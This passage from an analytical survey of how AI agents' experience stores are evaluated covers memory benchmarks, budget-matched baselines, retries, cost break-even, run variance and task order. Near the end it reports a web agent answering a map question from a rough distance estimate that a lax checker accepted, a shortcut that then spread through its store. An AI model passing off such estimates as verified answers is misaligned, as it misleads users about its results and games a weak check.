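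The table shows results for the model GLM-5.1 in the Hermes framework, averaged over three runs, and the range of gaps across all seven models tested. Some published gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the rounded scores.

| Capability | Scenarios | Episodes | Store off | Store on | Gap | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5 | 41 | 0.51 | 0.74 | +0.23 | +0.23 to +0.37 |
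| Procedural reuse | 8 | 64 | 0.44 | 0.53 | +0.09 | +0.03 to +0.19 |
| Information gathering | 6 | 48 | 0.59 | 0.69 | +0.11 | +0.05 to +0.11 |
| Update | 7 | 51 | 0.53 | 0.90 | +0.36 | +0.12 to +0.36 |
| Overall | 26 | 204 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.20 | +0.13 to +0.24 |

Completing the task counts for 80% of the score and recovering from tool errors for 20%. An agent that makes no tool errors can therefore get 0.2 without accomplishing anything, and a score of 0.52 does not mean that the agent solved half the tasks. The gap is easier to interpret. Every model gained from its store, but mostly by remembering facts and corrections that it had no other way of knowing. The gains from reusing procedures were much smaller, although that is closest to getting better at a job.

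Two agents can have the same overall gap but differ on individual capabilities. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both had a gap of +0.13. Hermes gained on all four capabilities, while nanobot gained 0.37 on updates and little on memory, and lost 0.06 on procedures. Xue and colleagues also check the logs for signs that the agent saved the right information, retrieved it and applied it. These checks matter because an agent can store information without ever retrieving it, or retrieve it and use it badly, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the evidence score was 0.64 for Hermes and 0.57 for nanobot.

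That difference is suggestive at most. Correct answers raise several parts of the evidence score, so it is not independent of the task score. Agent-Zero had an evidence score of 0.39 even though its store made its results worse. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not prove causation. A more direct test would be to delete or corrupt the saved entry and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

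The on-off gap can also grow because the score with the store off gets worse. In one experiment, Xue and colleagues modified Hermes so that it had to consult its saved records before answering questions that depended on them. The overall gap rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but the score with the store on fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The modified agent did worse in both conditions, and its score fell more with the store off. Ranking the two versions by gap would favor the worse one, so a gap should always be reported with both scores.

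PAST-Bench gives good evidence that saved information improves later episodes, but little about whether the improvement continues, because each scenario has only seven to nine episodes and the result is a single average. The tasks are also synthetic. Coding agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generated both the tasks and the graders, and these two models were later among those tested.

### S³Gym: practice first, then stricter tests

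*S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has agents explore first and then take held-out tests. The agents practice on easier versions of seven text-based games, and the test versions are usually stricter or harder. In Chess, the agent has to work out how the pieces move and predict their positions. In Nullify, it combines numbers so that they cancel out. In Trust Evolution, it chooses whether to cooperate with or cheat opponents whose strategies it doesn't know.

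The game program calculates a true score for every action but hides it during practice, so the agent must estimate the value of its actions from what happens on the board. The agent plays 30 practice episodes and takes a three-episode test before practice begins and after every third practice episode. Practice and test episodes use different random starting positions, and nothing from the tests enters the store.

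The main experiment compared two ways of using the practice episodes. One puts the raw history into the prompt, with the agent's own score for each action. The other has the model condense that history into a list of tips. The last two columns of the table show how many of the seven models improved more with each method than with the other. Where the two numbers add up to six, one model improved equally with both.

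| Game | Practice | Test | Summary better | Raw history better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 12 pieces | 22 pieces | 3 | 3 |
| Minesweeper | Two extra lives | First mine ends the game | 3 | 4 |
| Nullify | Shorter expressions | Longer expressions | 4 | 2 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 3 × 7 field | 5 × 6 field | 3 | 4 |
| Snake | Collisions have no effect | Collisions end the game | 3 | 4 |
| Tetris | 10 × 10 board | 8 × 8 board | 5 | 1 |
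| Trust Evolution | Mostly easy opponents | All opponents equally likely | 4 | 3 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of knowledge each game needs. A rule such as "keep the surface flat" is useful on any Tetris board, whereas Plants vs. Zombies depends on exactly where and when the zombies arrive, which a summary leaves out. The explanation is plausible, but the counts give it little support, because only Tetris has a clear majority and a split of four to three could easily arise by chance.

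Using summaries instead of raw history often had a large effect on individual models. In Chess, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.53 with summaries and 0.02 with raw history, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.21 with summaries and 0.55 with raw history. In Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5 did worse with summaries, averaging 33.5 instead of 44.0.

Besides the average and the best score, Shi and colleagues report the area by which the test scores exceed the first one:

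$$\text{AUC}^{+} = \int_0^{30} \max\big(0,\; y(x) - y(0)\big)\,dx$$

Here $y(x)$ is the test score after $x$ practice episodes. The measure is higher when improvement lasts, but it counts only rises above the first score, so an agent whose scores merely fluctuate will get a positive value. The measure also depends heavily on $y(0)$, which comes from only three episodes.

GPT-5.5 in Plants vs. Zombies illustrates the second problem. Its area was 548.5 with raw history and 33.2 with summaries, a sixteenfold difference, although the averages differ by less than a third. The published figures imply that, before either agent had any experience to use, the one with raw history scored below 30 points and the one with summaries scored above 30. Part of the sixteenfold difference therefore comes from their different starting scores. Repeating the test at every checkpoint with an agent that has no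 store would give a more reliable baseline than a single first test.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues also trained the weights of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its practice games over 19 rounds. In Trust Evolution, its score rose from 0 to as much as 30, though the average after training was 8.7. In Plants vs. Zombies, it dropped from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there. In Minesweeper, Nullify and Tetris, it scored zero throughout. Those zeros are a floor, so the model may have learned something in these games but not enough to earn a point. The comparison is also loose because the agents with stores ran on much larger models.

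Agents that judged their own actions more accurately did not seem to improve more. The agents' estimates of whether an action had earned anything matched the true scores about 50% of the time in Chess and 88% in Plants vs. Zombies. Across all games, the correlation between this agreement and the improvement at the next test was −0.01. This is weak evidence that judgement doesn't matter, because with only three episodes per test, chance could hide a moderate relationship.

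### Own experience or a supplied set

In most of these tests, agents learn from episodes they played themselves. This is how they would learn in real use, but it makes their stores hard to compare. An agent that explores well fills its store with better material, so a higher final score may reflect better exploration rather than better storage and retrieval. And if two agents never make the same mistakes, no one can tell which learns better from a given mistake.

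Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, supply agents with recorded experience. They collected 1,821 episodes from six kinds of task, using several models and agent designs, and labelled the mistakes in each. The collection covers more mistakes than one agent would make, though the difference varies by task. For household tasks in ALFWorld, a single agent produced 239 distinct failures, compared with 1,011 in the full set. For planning group trips, the numbers were 206 and 232.

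To test an agent, the researchers first give it a record containing a particular kind of mistake. They may then add as many as nine records without that kind of mistake. Finally, they place the agent in another recorded episode, just before the same kind of mistake occurred, and let it continue. The *failure avoidance rate* is the share of cases in which the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

This rate can show learning that doesn't show up in scores. On Jericho, a collection of difficult text adventures, the scores of seven agents running on Qwen3-32B ranged only from 23.0% to 25.0%. The failure avoidance rate was 30.1% for ReAct, which has no store, and 43.1% for ReMem, which has one. Avoiding one mistake is rarely enough to finish a long adventure, so an agent can repeat fewer mistakes without scoring much higher. But a user gains little from an agent that avoids an old mistake and fails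 in a new way. The automatic method for judging whether an agent repeated a mistake was also right in only 81.8% of the cases checked.

Because Huang and colleagues control the records, they can vary one thing at a time. On Jericho, most agents avoided the mistake much less often when nine other records came after the relevant one. They also did worse when the relevant record came from a different part of the game collection. In that condition, with no other records in between, every agent with a store scored below ReAct's 23.9%. If agents gathered their own experience, it would be difficult to separate the effect of intervening episodes from that of less similar ones.

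A supplied set of records doesn't test everything a store has to do in practice. The agent doesn't choose what to try, and it may receive records of mistakes it would never make. Handwritten records may also be cleaner or more misleading than those an agent would produce. Someone comparing two store designs should therefore give both the same records, while someone deciding whether to use an agent should let it gather its own. PAST-Bench uses both approaches. Its information-gathering scenarios begin with records already in place, so their gaps measure whether an agent consults what it has been given. The other scenarios also require the agent to save the right thing first.

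## Comparing a store with extra attempts and extra computation

Switching a store off removes its contents, but also the model calls that judge episodes and write entries, the retrieved text that lengthens each prompt, and in some designs a second try at the task. Any of these extras can raise a score even if the agent has learned nothing, because an extra call may produce a better plan, a longer prompt may lead the model to deliberate more, and a second try may succeed by luck. A fairer comparison uses a *budget-matched baseline*, an agent without a store that is allowed about as much computation as the agent with one.

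Using a store can add a lot of computation. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, counted every token that web agents used on WebArena's shopping site. With Gemini 3 Flash, a plain agent used about 48,000 tokens per task, and the same agent with AWM, the store of workflows, used about 70,800. Judging episodes and writing workflows took 6,300 of the extra tokens. The other 16,500 were in the agent's own calls, largely because the harness repeats the workflows in the prompt at every step.

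### Average success, any-of-k success and recovery rate

When an agent gets several attempts at each task, a study can report more than one success rate. *Average success*, $s_1$, is the share of all attempts that succeed. For any-of-k success, $s_k$, a task counts if at least one of its $k$ attempts succeeds. The *recovery rate* expresses the difference as a share of the average failure rate:

$$R = \frac{s_k - s_1}{1 - s_1}$$

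In an invented example, an agent without a store makes four attempts at each of five requests, and the shop resets after every attempt.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a price | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cancel an order | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| List March's best sellers | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Merge two product pages | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Correct a tax report | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

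Ten of the 20 attempts succeed, so average success is 50%. The agent solves three of the five requests at least once, so any-of-4 success is 60%. This gives $R = (0.6 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 20\%$. The agent keeps nothing between attempts, so none of the ten-point difference comes from learning.

The recovery rate $R$ differs from the share of first-attempt failures that the agent later corrects. In the table, the agent later solved one of the three requests it failed on the first attempt, so this share is a third. If its four attempts at the best-seller list had come in the opposite order, the agent would have failed only two requests on the first attempt and later solved neither. The share would then be zero, but $R$ would still be 20%.

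A tester cannot work out the benefit of retries from average success alone, because retries help more when failures are random than when the agent fails the same tasks every time. If every attempt at each task had an independent 50% chance of success, average success would be 50%, but the expected any-of-4 success would be $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. The baseline therefore has to retry the same tasks that the agent with the store attempts.

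### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Researchers made this comparison for coding agents before they made it for experience stores. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues re-ran three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with simpler baselines. The agents were Reflexion, LDB (which debugs its programs step by step) and LATS (which searches through alternative solutions). The "retry" baseline asks the model again, up to five times, until a program passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random in later attempts. The table gives averages over five runs with GPT-4.

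| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best of the elaborate agents at well under half the cost, and Reflexion did no better than a single attempt. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluations need to control for cost even when money is no concern, because otherwise a higher score might come only from repeated attempts. However, HumanEval was easy for GPT-4, which left little room for any method to stand out.

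*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing a failed program with writing a new one from scratch. In a repair, the model sees the failed program and the error message, explains the mistake and tries to fix it. Starting with a varied set of first drafts helped more than repeatedly repairing a few. On 300 harder problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as it did by writing the same number of programs from scratch when it wrote ten first drafts and repaired each failed draft once, but only 0.97 times as well when it wrote two first drafts and made ten repairs of each.

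Poor diagnosis seems to have been the main obstacle to repair. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the mistakes, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Similarly, a note about a failure in an experience store can help only if the model diagnosed the failure correctly.

*VRL-Bench* (2026) applied the same standard to stores. It gave Reflexion, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE six trials per task and compared them with an agent that made six attempts without memory. Across two web environments and three models, ACE did better than plain retries in five of the six settings, Reflexion did in four, and Dynamic Cheatsheet did in two. The clearest gain was 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 25), for Reflexion with GPT-5.4 nano on a shopping site. Notes can therefore improve results beyond what retries achieve, but none of the three methods did so in all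 six settings.

For a fair comparison, an agent that retries must also get the same feedback as the agent with the store. If an agent learns that its answer to a four-option question was wrong, a random guess among the remaining options has a one-in-three chance of being right instead of one in four. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, used a baseline in which the model was told only that its answer was incorrect and was asked again. The gains were small and inconsistent, and some came from having fewer options left.

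For tasks with graded scores instead of a pass or fail, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) derives a reference line. Suppose one competitor submits the best of $n$ independent attempts and another the best of $m$. Each of the $n + m$ attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds that the first competitor wins are $n$ to $m$. On the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, this is a lead of $400 \log_{10}(n/m)$ points. Ten times as many attempts therefore give a lead of 400 points on any such task. If an agent gains less than this from ten times as many tokens, it would do at least as well by using them for independent attempts, provided that someone can pick out the best one.

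### Three stores against a plain agent with more steps

Hajimiri and colleagues applied budget matching to experience stores. They tested AWM, ReasoningBank and ASI (the store of checked Python functions) on 655 WebArena tasks from four sites. An agent with a store could take up to 10 steps per task, while the plain agent could take up to 15 because it used no tokens to write or read a store. They ran each combination of agent and model three times, and the token counts include the calls that write, check and retrieve entries.

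| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8% (73.6K) | 32.7% (90.2K) | 42.1% (95.5K) |
| AWM | 39.3% (99.3K) | 27.0% (88.5K) | 38.0% (115.0K) |
| ASI | 41.0% (107.3K) | 29.0% (99.8K) | 40.2% (125.8K) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (82.6K) | 24.6% (81.0K) | 37.0% (101.9K) |

The figures are average success and, in brackets, thousands of tokens per task. The plain agent solved the most tasks with each of the three models. It also used the fewest tokens with Gemini and Qwen.

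The plain agent had another advantage, though. A simple rule removed duplicate text from the web pages it read, while the stores ran as their developers had released them. Hajimiri and colleagues tested the extra steps and the pruning separately with Gemini. Weighting their results by the number of tasks on each site gives these averages:

| Plain agent | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
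| 10 steps | 41.4% | 72.7K |
| 10 steps, pruned | 42.6% | 63.9K |
| 15 steps | 45.4% | 82.7K |
| 15 steps, pruned | 44.8% | 73.6K |

The extra steps produced most of the improvement, and pruning mainly saved tokens. Even without pruning, the 15-step agent beat all three stores. It used about as many tokens as ReasoningBank and fewer than the other two.

In the first row, which matters more, the plain agent solved 41.4% of tasks with the same 10 steps and no pruning, slightly more than any agent with a store. So the stores produced no average gain that extra computation could explain. Two gains appeared on individual sites. AWM beat the 10-step agent by 2.2 points on the Reddit-like forum, and ASI beat it by 4.0 points on the shop's admin site. But the unpruned 15-step agent tied with AWM on the forum and beat ASI by 4.4 points on the admin site, using fewer tokens in each case.

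The budgets matched only roughly, because no one can know in advance how many tokens a web task will take. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used more tokens than AWM and ReasoningBank, so that part of the comparison favours the plain agent. The step limit could also have put the agents with stores at a disadvantage. Hajimiri and colleagues raised the limits to 15 steps with a store and 20 without, using Qwen on three sites. The plain agent then led ASI by only 1.2 points, but ASI used 37% more tokens.

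ReasoningBank's result is harder to interpret because the store ran in different software, with different prompts and more random output. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) shows that such differences can account for most of one store's lead over another. With a DeepSeek model, the paper's own store scored 89.3 and ACE scored 80.4. The corresponding agents without stores scored 79.8 and 72.0, so the stores added 9.5 and 8.4 points, and most of the 8.9-point lead came from the rest of the harness. Each store should therefore be compared with an agent that has no store but runs in the same harness. Hajimiri and colleagues' main comparison did not include this baseline for ReasoningBank.

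Extra steps can replace a store only if the agent can find the missing information during the episode. The tasks in WebArena and in a smaller test on workplace software were largely self-contained, and in the workplace test the plain agent tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%. In PAST-Bench, the agent could learn the rule about observers only in an earlier session, so extra steps would not reveal it. Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that stores could do better on tasks that depend more on memory.

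### Eight attempts and no way to choose between them

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, measured how well a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performs with retries alone. The agent made eight attempts at each task on four WebArena sites and kept nothing from one attempt to the next.

| Site | Average success | Any-of-8 success | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 53.4% | 65.7% | 26.4% |
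| Shop admin | 78.9% | 88.9% | 47.4% |
| Reddit | 56.8% | 63.6% | 15.7% |
| GitLab | 67.9% | 76.1% | 25.5% |
| Mean of sites | 64.3% | 73.6% | 28.8% |

The mean difference of 9.3 points is larger than many gains developers have reported for stores. Song and colleagues argue that a method for learning from experience should have to beat direct retries under the same feedback and success criterion.

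The results also show the limits of retrying, since the agent failed all eight attempts on about a quarter of the tasks. If every independent attempt at every task had the same 64.3% chance of success, the agent would have solved almost all of them at least once. Many failures were therefore not due to chance, and a store that supplied the missing knowledge could help with tasks that retrying doesn't solve.

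Raising this model's limit from 30 steps to 50 added only 0.9 points on the same sites, probably because most episodes already ended before step 30. In a separate analysis of the study's own agent with a store, episodes on these sites averaged eight or nine steps. The 10-step limit in Hajimiri and colleagues' study would have cut off many more episodes, which may be why five extra steps helped there.

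An any-of-8 score of 73.6% means that at least one of eight attempts was correct on 73.6% of the tasks. A user would get the right result that often only if something could identify a correct attempt. A programmer may have tests that do this, but a shop owner who asks how much customers spent in March usually doesn't know the answer. If the agent changes the shop's data, each retry also requires undoing the previous attempt.

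A model can judge whether an attempt succeeded, but its mistakes matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, on both correct and incorrect attempts, and the agent keeps trying until the judge approves one. If the agent has a 50% chance of success at each attempt, 80% of the approved attempts will be correct. If its chance is only 10%, the judge will approve 8% of all attempts correctly and 18% wrongly, so only 31% of the approved attempts will be correct. In a budget-matched test in *EvoMAS* (2026), a study of automatically designed teams of agents, a coding agent solved 33.6% of tasks with one attempt and 37.8% when a model chose the best of ten, but the ten attempts used about 17 times as many tokens.

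Average success with a store is therefore not directly comparable with any-of-k success without one. On the same four sites, attempts with Hippo's own store succeeded 71.8% of the time on average. This is below the 73.6% for eight retries, but it doesn't require anyone to choose the right attempt. For a user who can't reliably check which attempts succeeded, the relevant comparison is with 64.3%.

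### Three passes over the same questions

Repeated attempts can also look like learning when a study reports cumulative results. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that share experience with one another. The agents went three times through 165 questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use for general assistants, and updated their stores after each attempt using feedback from the evaluation.

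| | Cumulative success | Questions solved so far |
|---|---|---|
| No store, one pass | 52.1% | 86 |
| With store, pass 1 | 56.4% | 93 |
| With store, passes 1–2 | 67.9% | 112 |
| With store, passes 1–3 | 74.5% | 123 |

This 22-point gain is not necessarily due to experience, because the baseline had one attempt per question, while the agents with a store had three by the end. A cumulative score counts a question as solved even if the agent gets it wrong in a later pass, so the score can never fall. It would probably rise for an agent with no store as well, because some failures are bad luck. Li and colleagues state that the baseline does not control for repeated attempts and that the results do not show generalisation to unseen tasks.

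The experiment lacks a comparison with an agent that has no store and makes three attempts at each question. If that agent also solved 123 questions at least once, the rise would not be evidence of learning. If it solved 100, the store would probably account for the other 23, provided both agents had the same feedback. It would also help to report the number of questions solved in each pass, which can fall, unlike the number solved at least once.

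Only the first pass compares one attempt with one attempt, and the difference in that pass is 4.2 points, or seven questions. Li and colleagues also froze the store and tested it on 301 other GAIA questions. The agent answered 52.2% correctly with the store and 48.2% without it. These results suggest that the store adds about four points on new questions, if the difference is not due to chance. They do not show how much the store contributed to the later passes.

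### How many tasks before a store pays for itself

The strongest objection to these comparisons is that a store built once can help with many later tasks. If an agent explores a website once and then handles 10,000 requests there, the exploration adds little computation per request. Hajimiri and colleagues limit their conclusions to stores that the agent keeps updating during the test, and accept that the computation used to build a store beforehand should be counted differently.

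The break-even point depends on five quantities. Let $B$ be the cost of building the store, $c_1$ and $c_0$ the cost of a task with and without it, $G$ the gain in success rate and $v$ the value of a solved task. The store pays for itself after

$$N^* = \frac{B}{vG - (c_1 - c_0)}$$

tasks. If the denominator is zero or negative, it never does.

Suppose the shop owner pays $30 to build a store of experiences. The store raises the cost of a request from 10 to 12 cents and the success rate by four percentage points, and a solved request is worth $2. Each request then brings in an extra 8 cents on average and costs an extra 2, so the store pays for itself after $30/0.06 = 500$ requests, and an owner with only 200 requests would lose money.

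Giving the baseline the same budget changes the break-even point. If the owner could gain two points by spending the same 2 cents on extra steps, the store's remaining advantage would be worth 4 cents per request, and the break-even point would rise to 750 requests. If extra steps gained all four points, building the store would never be worthwhile.

Kapoor and colleagues give a real example of lowering cost at similar accuracy. They spent $2.71 searching for a short set of worked examples to put into GPT-3.5's prompt. The standard method cost 3 cents to set up but produced longer prompts. The shorter prompts saved about a fifth of a cent per question, so the search recovered its extra cost after 1,275 questions.

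Some stores cost far more to build. *Memorix* (2026) compares several memory systems on 99 tasks that share one project memory. Without memory, a task cost 8.9 cents. Memorix's own system cost $1.66 to build and averaged 9.9 cents per task with the build included. After the build, its tasks cost slightly less than those without memory, so it would break even after about 260 tasks if that saving continued. Another system, MemOS, averaged $9.94 per task, nearly all of it for building the memory. Its later tasks also cost slightly more than those without memory, so using it for more tasks would never save money.

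*EvoClawBench* (2026) found the same problem with skills that agents write for themselves. On 12 tasks, reusing a skill took no fewer tokens and cost no less than doing the task directly, so reuse never made up for the tokens or money spent writing the skill. Reuse did save time, and made up for the time spent writing the skills after 9 or 14 reuses, depending on when the agent wrote them. Scores were about a point lower with skills than without.

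Freezing a store would not necessarily eliminate its extra token use. AWM could stop writing workflows once it had learned a site's routines, but on the shopping site most of its extra tokens came from putting workflows into the prompt. The agent would keep using extra tokens for as long as it used the workflows, unless they shortened its episodes enough to compensate.

A store can also save money the first time an agent works through a set of tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents that operated business software through code instead of a browser. On the platform ServiceNow, the agent with a store cost 44 cents per task, 43.7% less than the agent without one. Checking its saved procedures took only one or two calls and spared it from exploring the same software interfaces again. The agents went through the tasks once, in a fixed order, so the exact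 saving may depend on which tasks came first.

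## Random variation, lucky prompts and task order

An agent with a store can beat a budget-matched baseline by luck alone. Suppose the shop owner runs the same agent on the same 200 requests twice, starting with an empty store each time. In one run, the sales report loads slowly at request 3, so the agent adds up the orders by hand, gets the right total and writes a note recommending that method. In the other run, the report loads in time and the note explains how to use it. From then on, the prompts for sales requests differ between the two runs. Their final scores may differ by many points, even though the agent's design is the same.

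### One accident changes the rest of the run

Very small differences can change the outcome of an episode. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents without stores on 500 bug-fixing tasks, running each of 12 configurations ten times. Within a configuration, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, set to zero. In one pair of runs, the model's first 93 tokens were identical, but it then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first wording led the agent to search a single file and patch the wrong place, while the second led it to search the whole directory and fix the bug correctly.

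Without a store, an accident such as a browser crash affects only one episode, so the tester can repeat that task and replace the result. Hajimiri and colleagues point out that doing this after the run has moved on doesn't work for an agent with a store, because later tasks have already used a store that lacks the right entry. They therefore repeated each affected task before starting the next one. Glitches that nobody notices can't be repaired this way, and still affect the rest of the run.

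The 200 episodes of a run are thus not independent evidence about a method, so a tester has to repeat the whole run several times, starting from an empty store each time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that "one run is one draw" and warns that even a convincing statistical test on one run of each method cannot show that the methods differ. Such a test can show only a difference between those two runs.

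Testing one finished store many times measures that store precisely, but it provides only one sample of the method that built it. Lin and colleagues froze a store built by SkillBoost and tested it 50 times on each of two held-out episodes. On the episode similar to its training, the agent with the store beat the agent without one by 0.82 points on average, but did worse in seven of the 50 tests. On the shifted episode, it did worse in 48. Yet SkillBoost's average gain on shifted episodes was positive in the main experiment, which used many separately built stores.

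### Two stores, three benchmarks and three orders

Ye and colleagues tested AWM and ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini, running each experiment three times. Besides WebArena, they used VisualWebArena, where tasks also require the agent to interpret images, and SCUBA, a set of tasks in customer-management software. The update step received the true result of each episode instead of a judge's guess, so judging errors can't explain the results. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, the agents with stores also worked through the tasks in two shuffled orders, three times each.

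| Benchmark | Order | No store | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 812 tasks | Default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| | Shuffle 1 | – | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| | Shuffle 2 | – | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, 910 tasks | Default | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| | Shuffle 1 | – | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| | Shuffle 2 | – | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, 267 tasks | Default | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, with a p-value of 0.23, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 23% of the time if the store had no effect. After three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07. The store may well help a little in this order, but six runs per agent were not enough to establish that it does.

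In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored on average 4.5 points below the agent without a store, and AWM more than 5 points below it. These losses are too large and too consistent to be ordinary variation between runs, but they don't occur everywhere. On VisualWebArena, shuffling lowered AWM's score by about two points and didn't lower ReasoningBank's. With two other models on WebArena, ReasoningBank in a shuffled order scored below the agent without a store, by 3.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 point with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

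Ye and colleagues also compared how much scores varied between runs with and without a store. They divided the three benchmarks into 12 groups of tasks, which gives 24 comparisons for the two stores. The standard deviation was higher with the store in 17 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for example, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without a store and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

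This is moderate evidence that stores amplify chance variation. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and both stores are compared with the same 12 baselines, so a baseline that happened to vary little makes both look worse. Variation rose in only 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A store can also reduce variation. *MEMO*, a memory method for text-based games, raised GPT-4o-mini's win rate from 25.1% to 49.5% and sharply reduced the variation between runs. Repeated runs are needed whether or not stores amplify chance variation, because results varied widely even without a store.

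### The hidden easy-to-hard order

WebArena's default order follows the task numbers, and its creators may have written the simpler tasks first. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of the agent without a store along this order. In two of the three plots, the rate started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about task 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks can fill its store with notes from successful episodes before it reaches the hard ones, but real users don't sort their requests from easy to hard.

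The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A direct test would include a hard-to-easy order, and in the Evo-Memory tests the simple store ExpRAG actually did better when hard tasks came first. The comparison also relies on a baseline that ran in the default order. Order shouldn't matter to an agent that stores nothing between tasks, if each website returns to the same state before every task. But if earlier tasks leave changes behind, such as a cancelled purchase, shuffling could make some tasks harder for any agent. Running the baseline in the shuffled orders too would show whether it did.

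Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of task order more strictly. They gave three methods the same five training episodes in three different orders, then the same held-out tests. The table shows the gain over an agent without a store.

| Method | Original order | Reversed | Another fixed order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Memory | +0.48 | +2.36 | +2.36 | +1.73 |
| SkillOpt | +5.62 | −3.85 | +0.91 | +0.89 |
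| SkillBoost | −0.21 | +5.89 | +0.62 | +2.10 |

Each method ranked first in one of the orders. Testing only the original order would have led to recommending SkillOpt, while testing only the reversed order would have suggested it was harmful. Lin and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed, but this doesn't make a model's output fully repeatable, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Separating the effect of task order from chance requires several runs in each order.

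### A shortcut that spread through the store

Ye and colleagues read some of the stored entries to find out why the stores did harm. Many recommended actions the agent could not take. Some advised using an API (an interface for programs), although the agent could only operate a browser. Others advised asking the user for confirmation, which could leave the agent waiting for a reply until time ran out.

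The clearest case is a task on the map site that asked whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The route planner failed to load, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. It got 21.7 km, multiplied this by 1.3 to estimate the road distance, and estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes. It answered "yes", and the checking program checked only for that answer.

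ReasoningBank then stored the method as a reliable fallback. On later tasks about travel times, the harness retrieved the entry and the agent estimated again, even though those tasks might require the planner's exact figure. The entry appeared at different points in different runs, and the earlier it appeared, the more often the agent used it. On the map tasks, ReasoningBank averaged 48.6%, compared with 53.2% without a store, and its standard deviation was three times as large. The shortcut could explain part of both differences, but Ye and colleagues did not test this by repeating the run without the entry.

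Ye and colleagues tried to repair the stores by giving the model that writes the entries the scoring rules, the result of each check and a record of failed clicks. They also told it to describe how the site works and to avoid APIs and requests for confirmation. In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank's score rose by 2.9 and 1.1 points. Ye and colleagues put this at 31% of the loss, but the share depends on the starting point. The published averages imply about 44% if the loss is measured against the agent without a store. The repaired agent still scored two to three points below that baseline. Most users also couldn't apply the full repair, because it uses scoring rules that contain the expected answers.

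### Variation between tasks and between runs

A score can change because the tester chose different tasks or because the agent did the same tasks differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of success on task $i$, then

$$\underbrace{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between tasks}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{between repeated attempts}}$$

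where $\bar{p}$ is the average chance of success. The GitLab results of Ye and colleagues are detailed enough to estimate each part. Without a store, the agent succeeded on average 53.9% of the time, so the total is $0.539 \times 0.461 \approx 0.248$. It solved 63.3% of the 180 tasks at least once in three runs and 45.0% every time, which leaves 18.3% with mixed results. Three attempts at a task give mixed results with probability $3p_i(1-p_i)$, so the part due to repeated attempts is about $0.183/3 = 0.061$. The part due to differences between tasks is the remaining 0.187.

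If the 180 episodes are independent, chance variation in the attempts gives a run's score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.061/180}$, or 1.8 points. Drawing 180 different tasks of the same kind would add a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.187/180}$, or 3.2 points, to be combined with the first by adding variances. Repeated runs on one fixed set of tasks therefore miss most of the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks.

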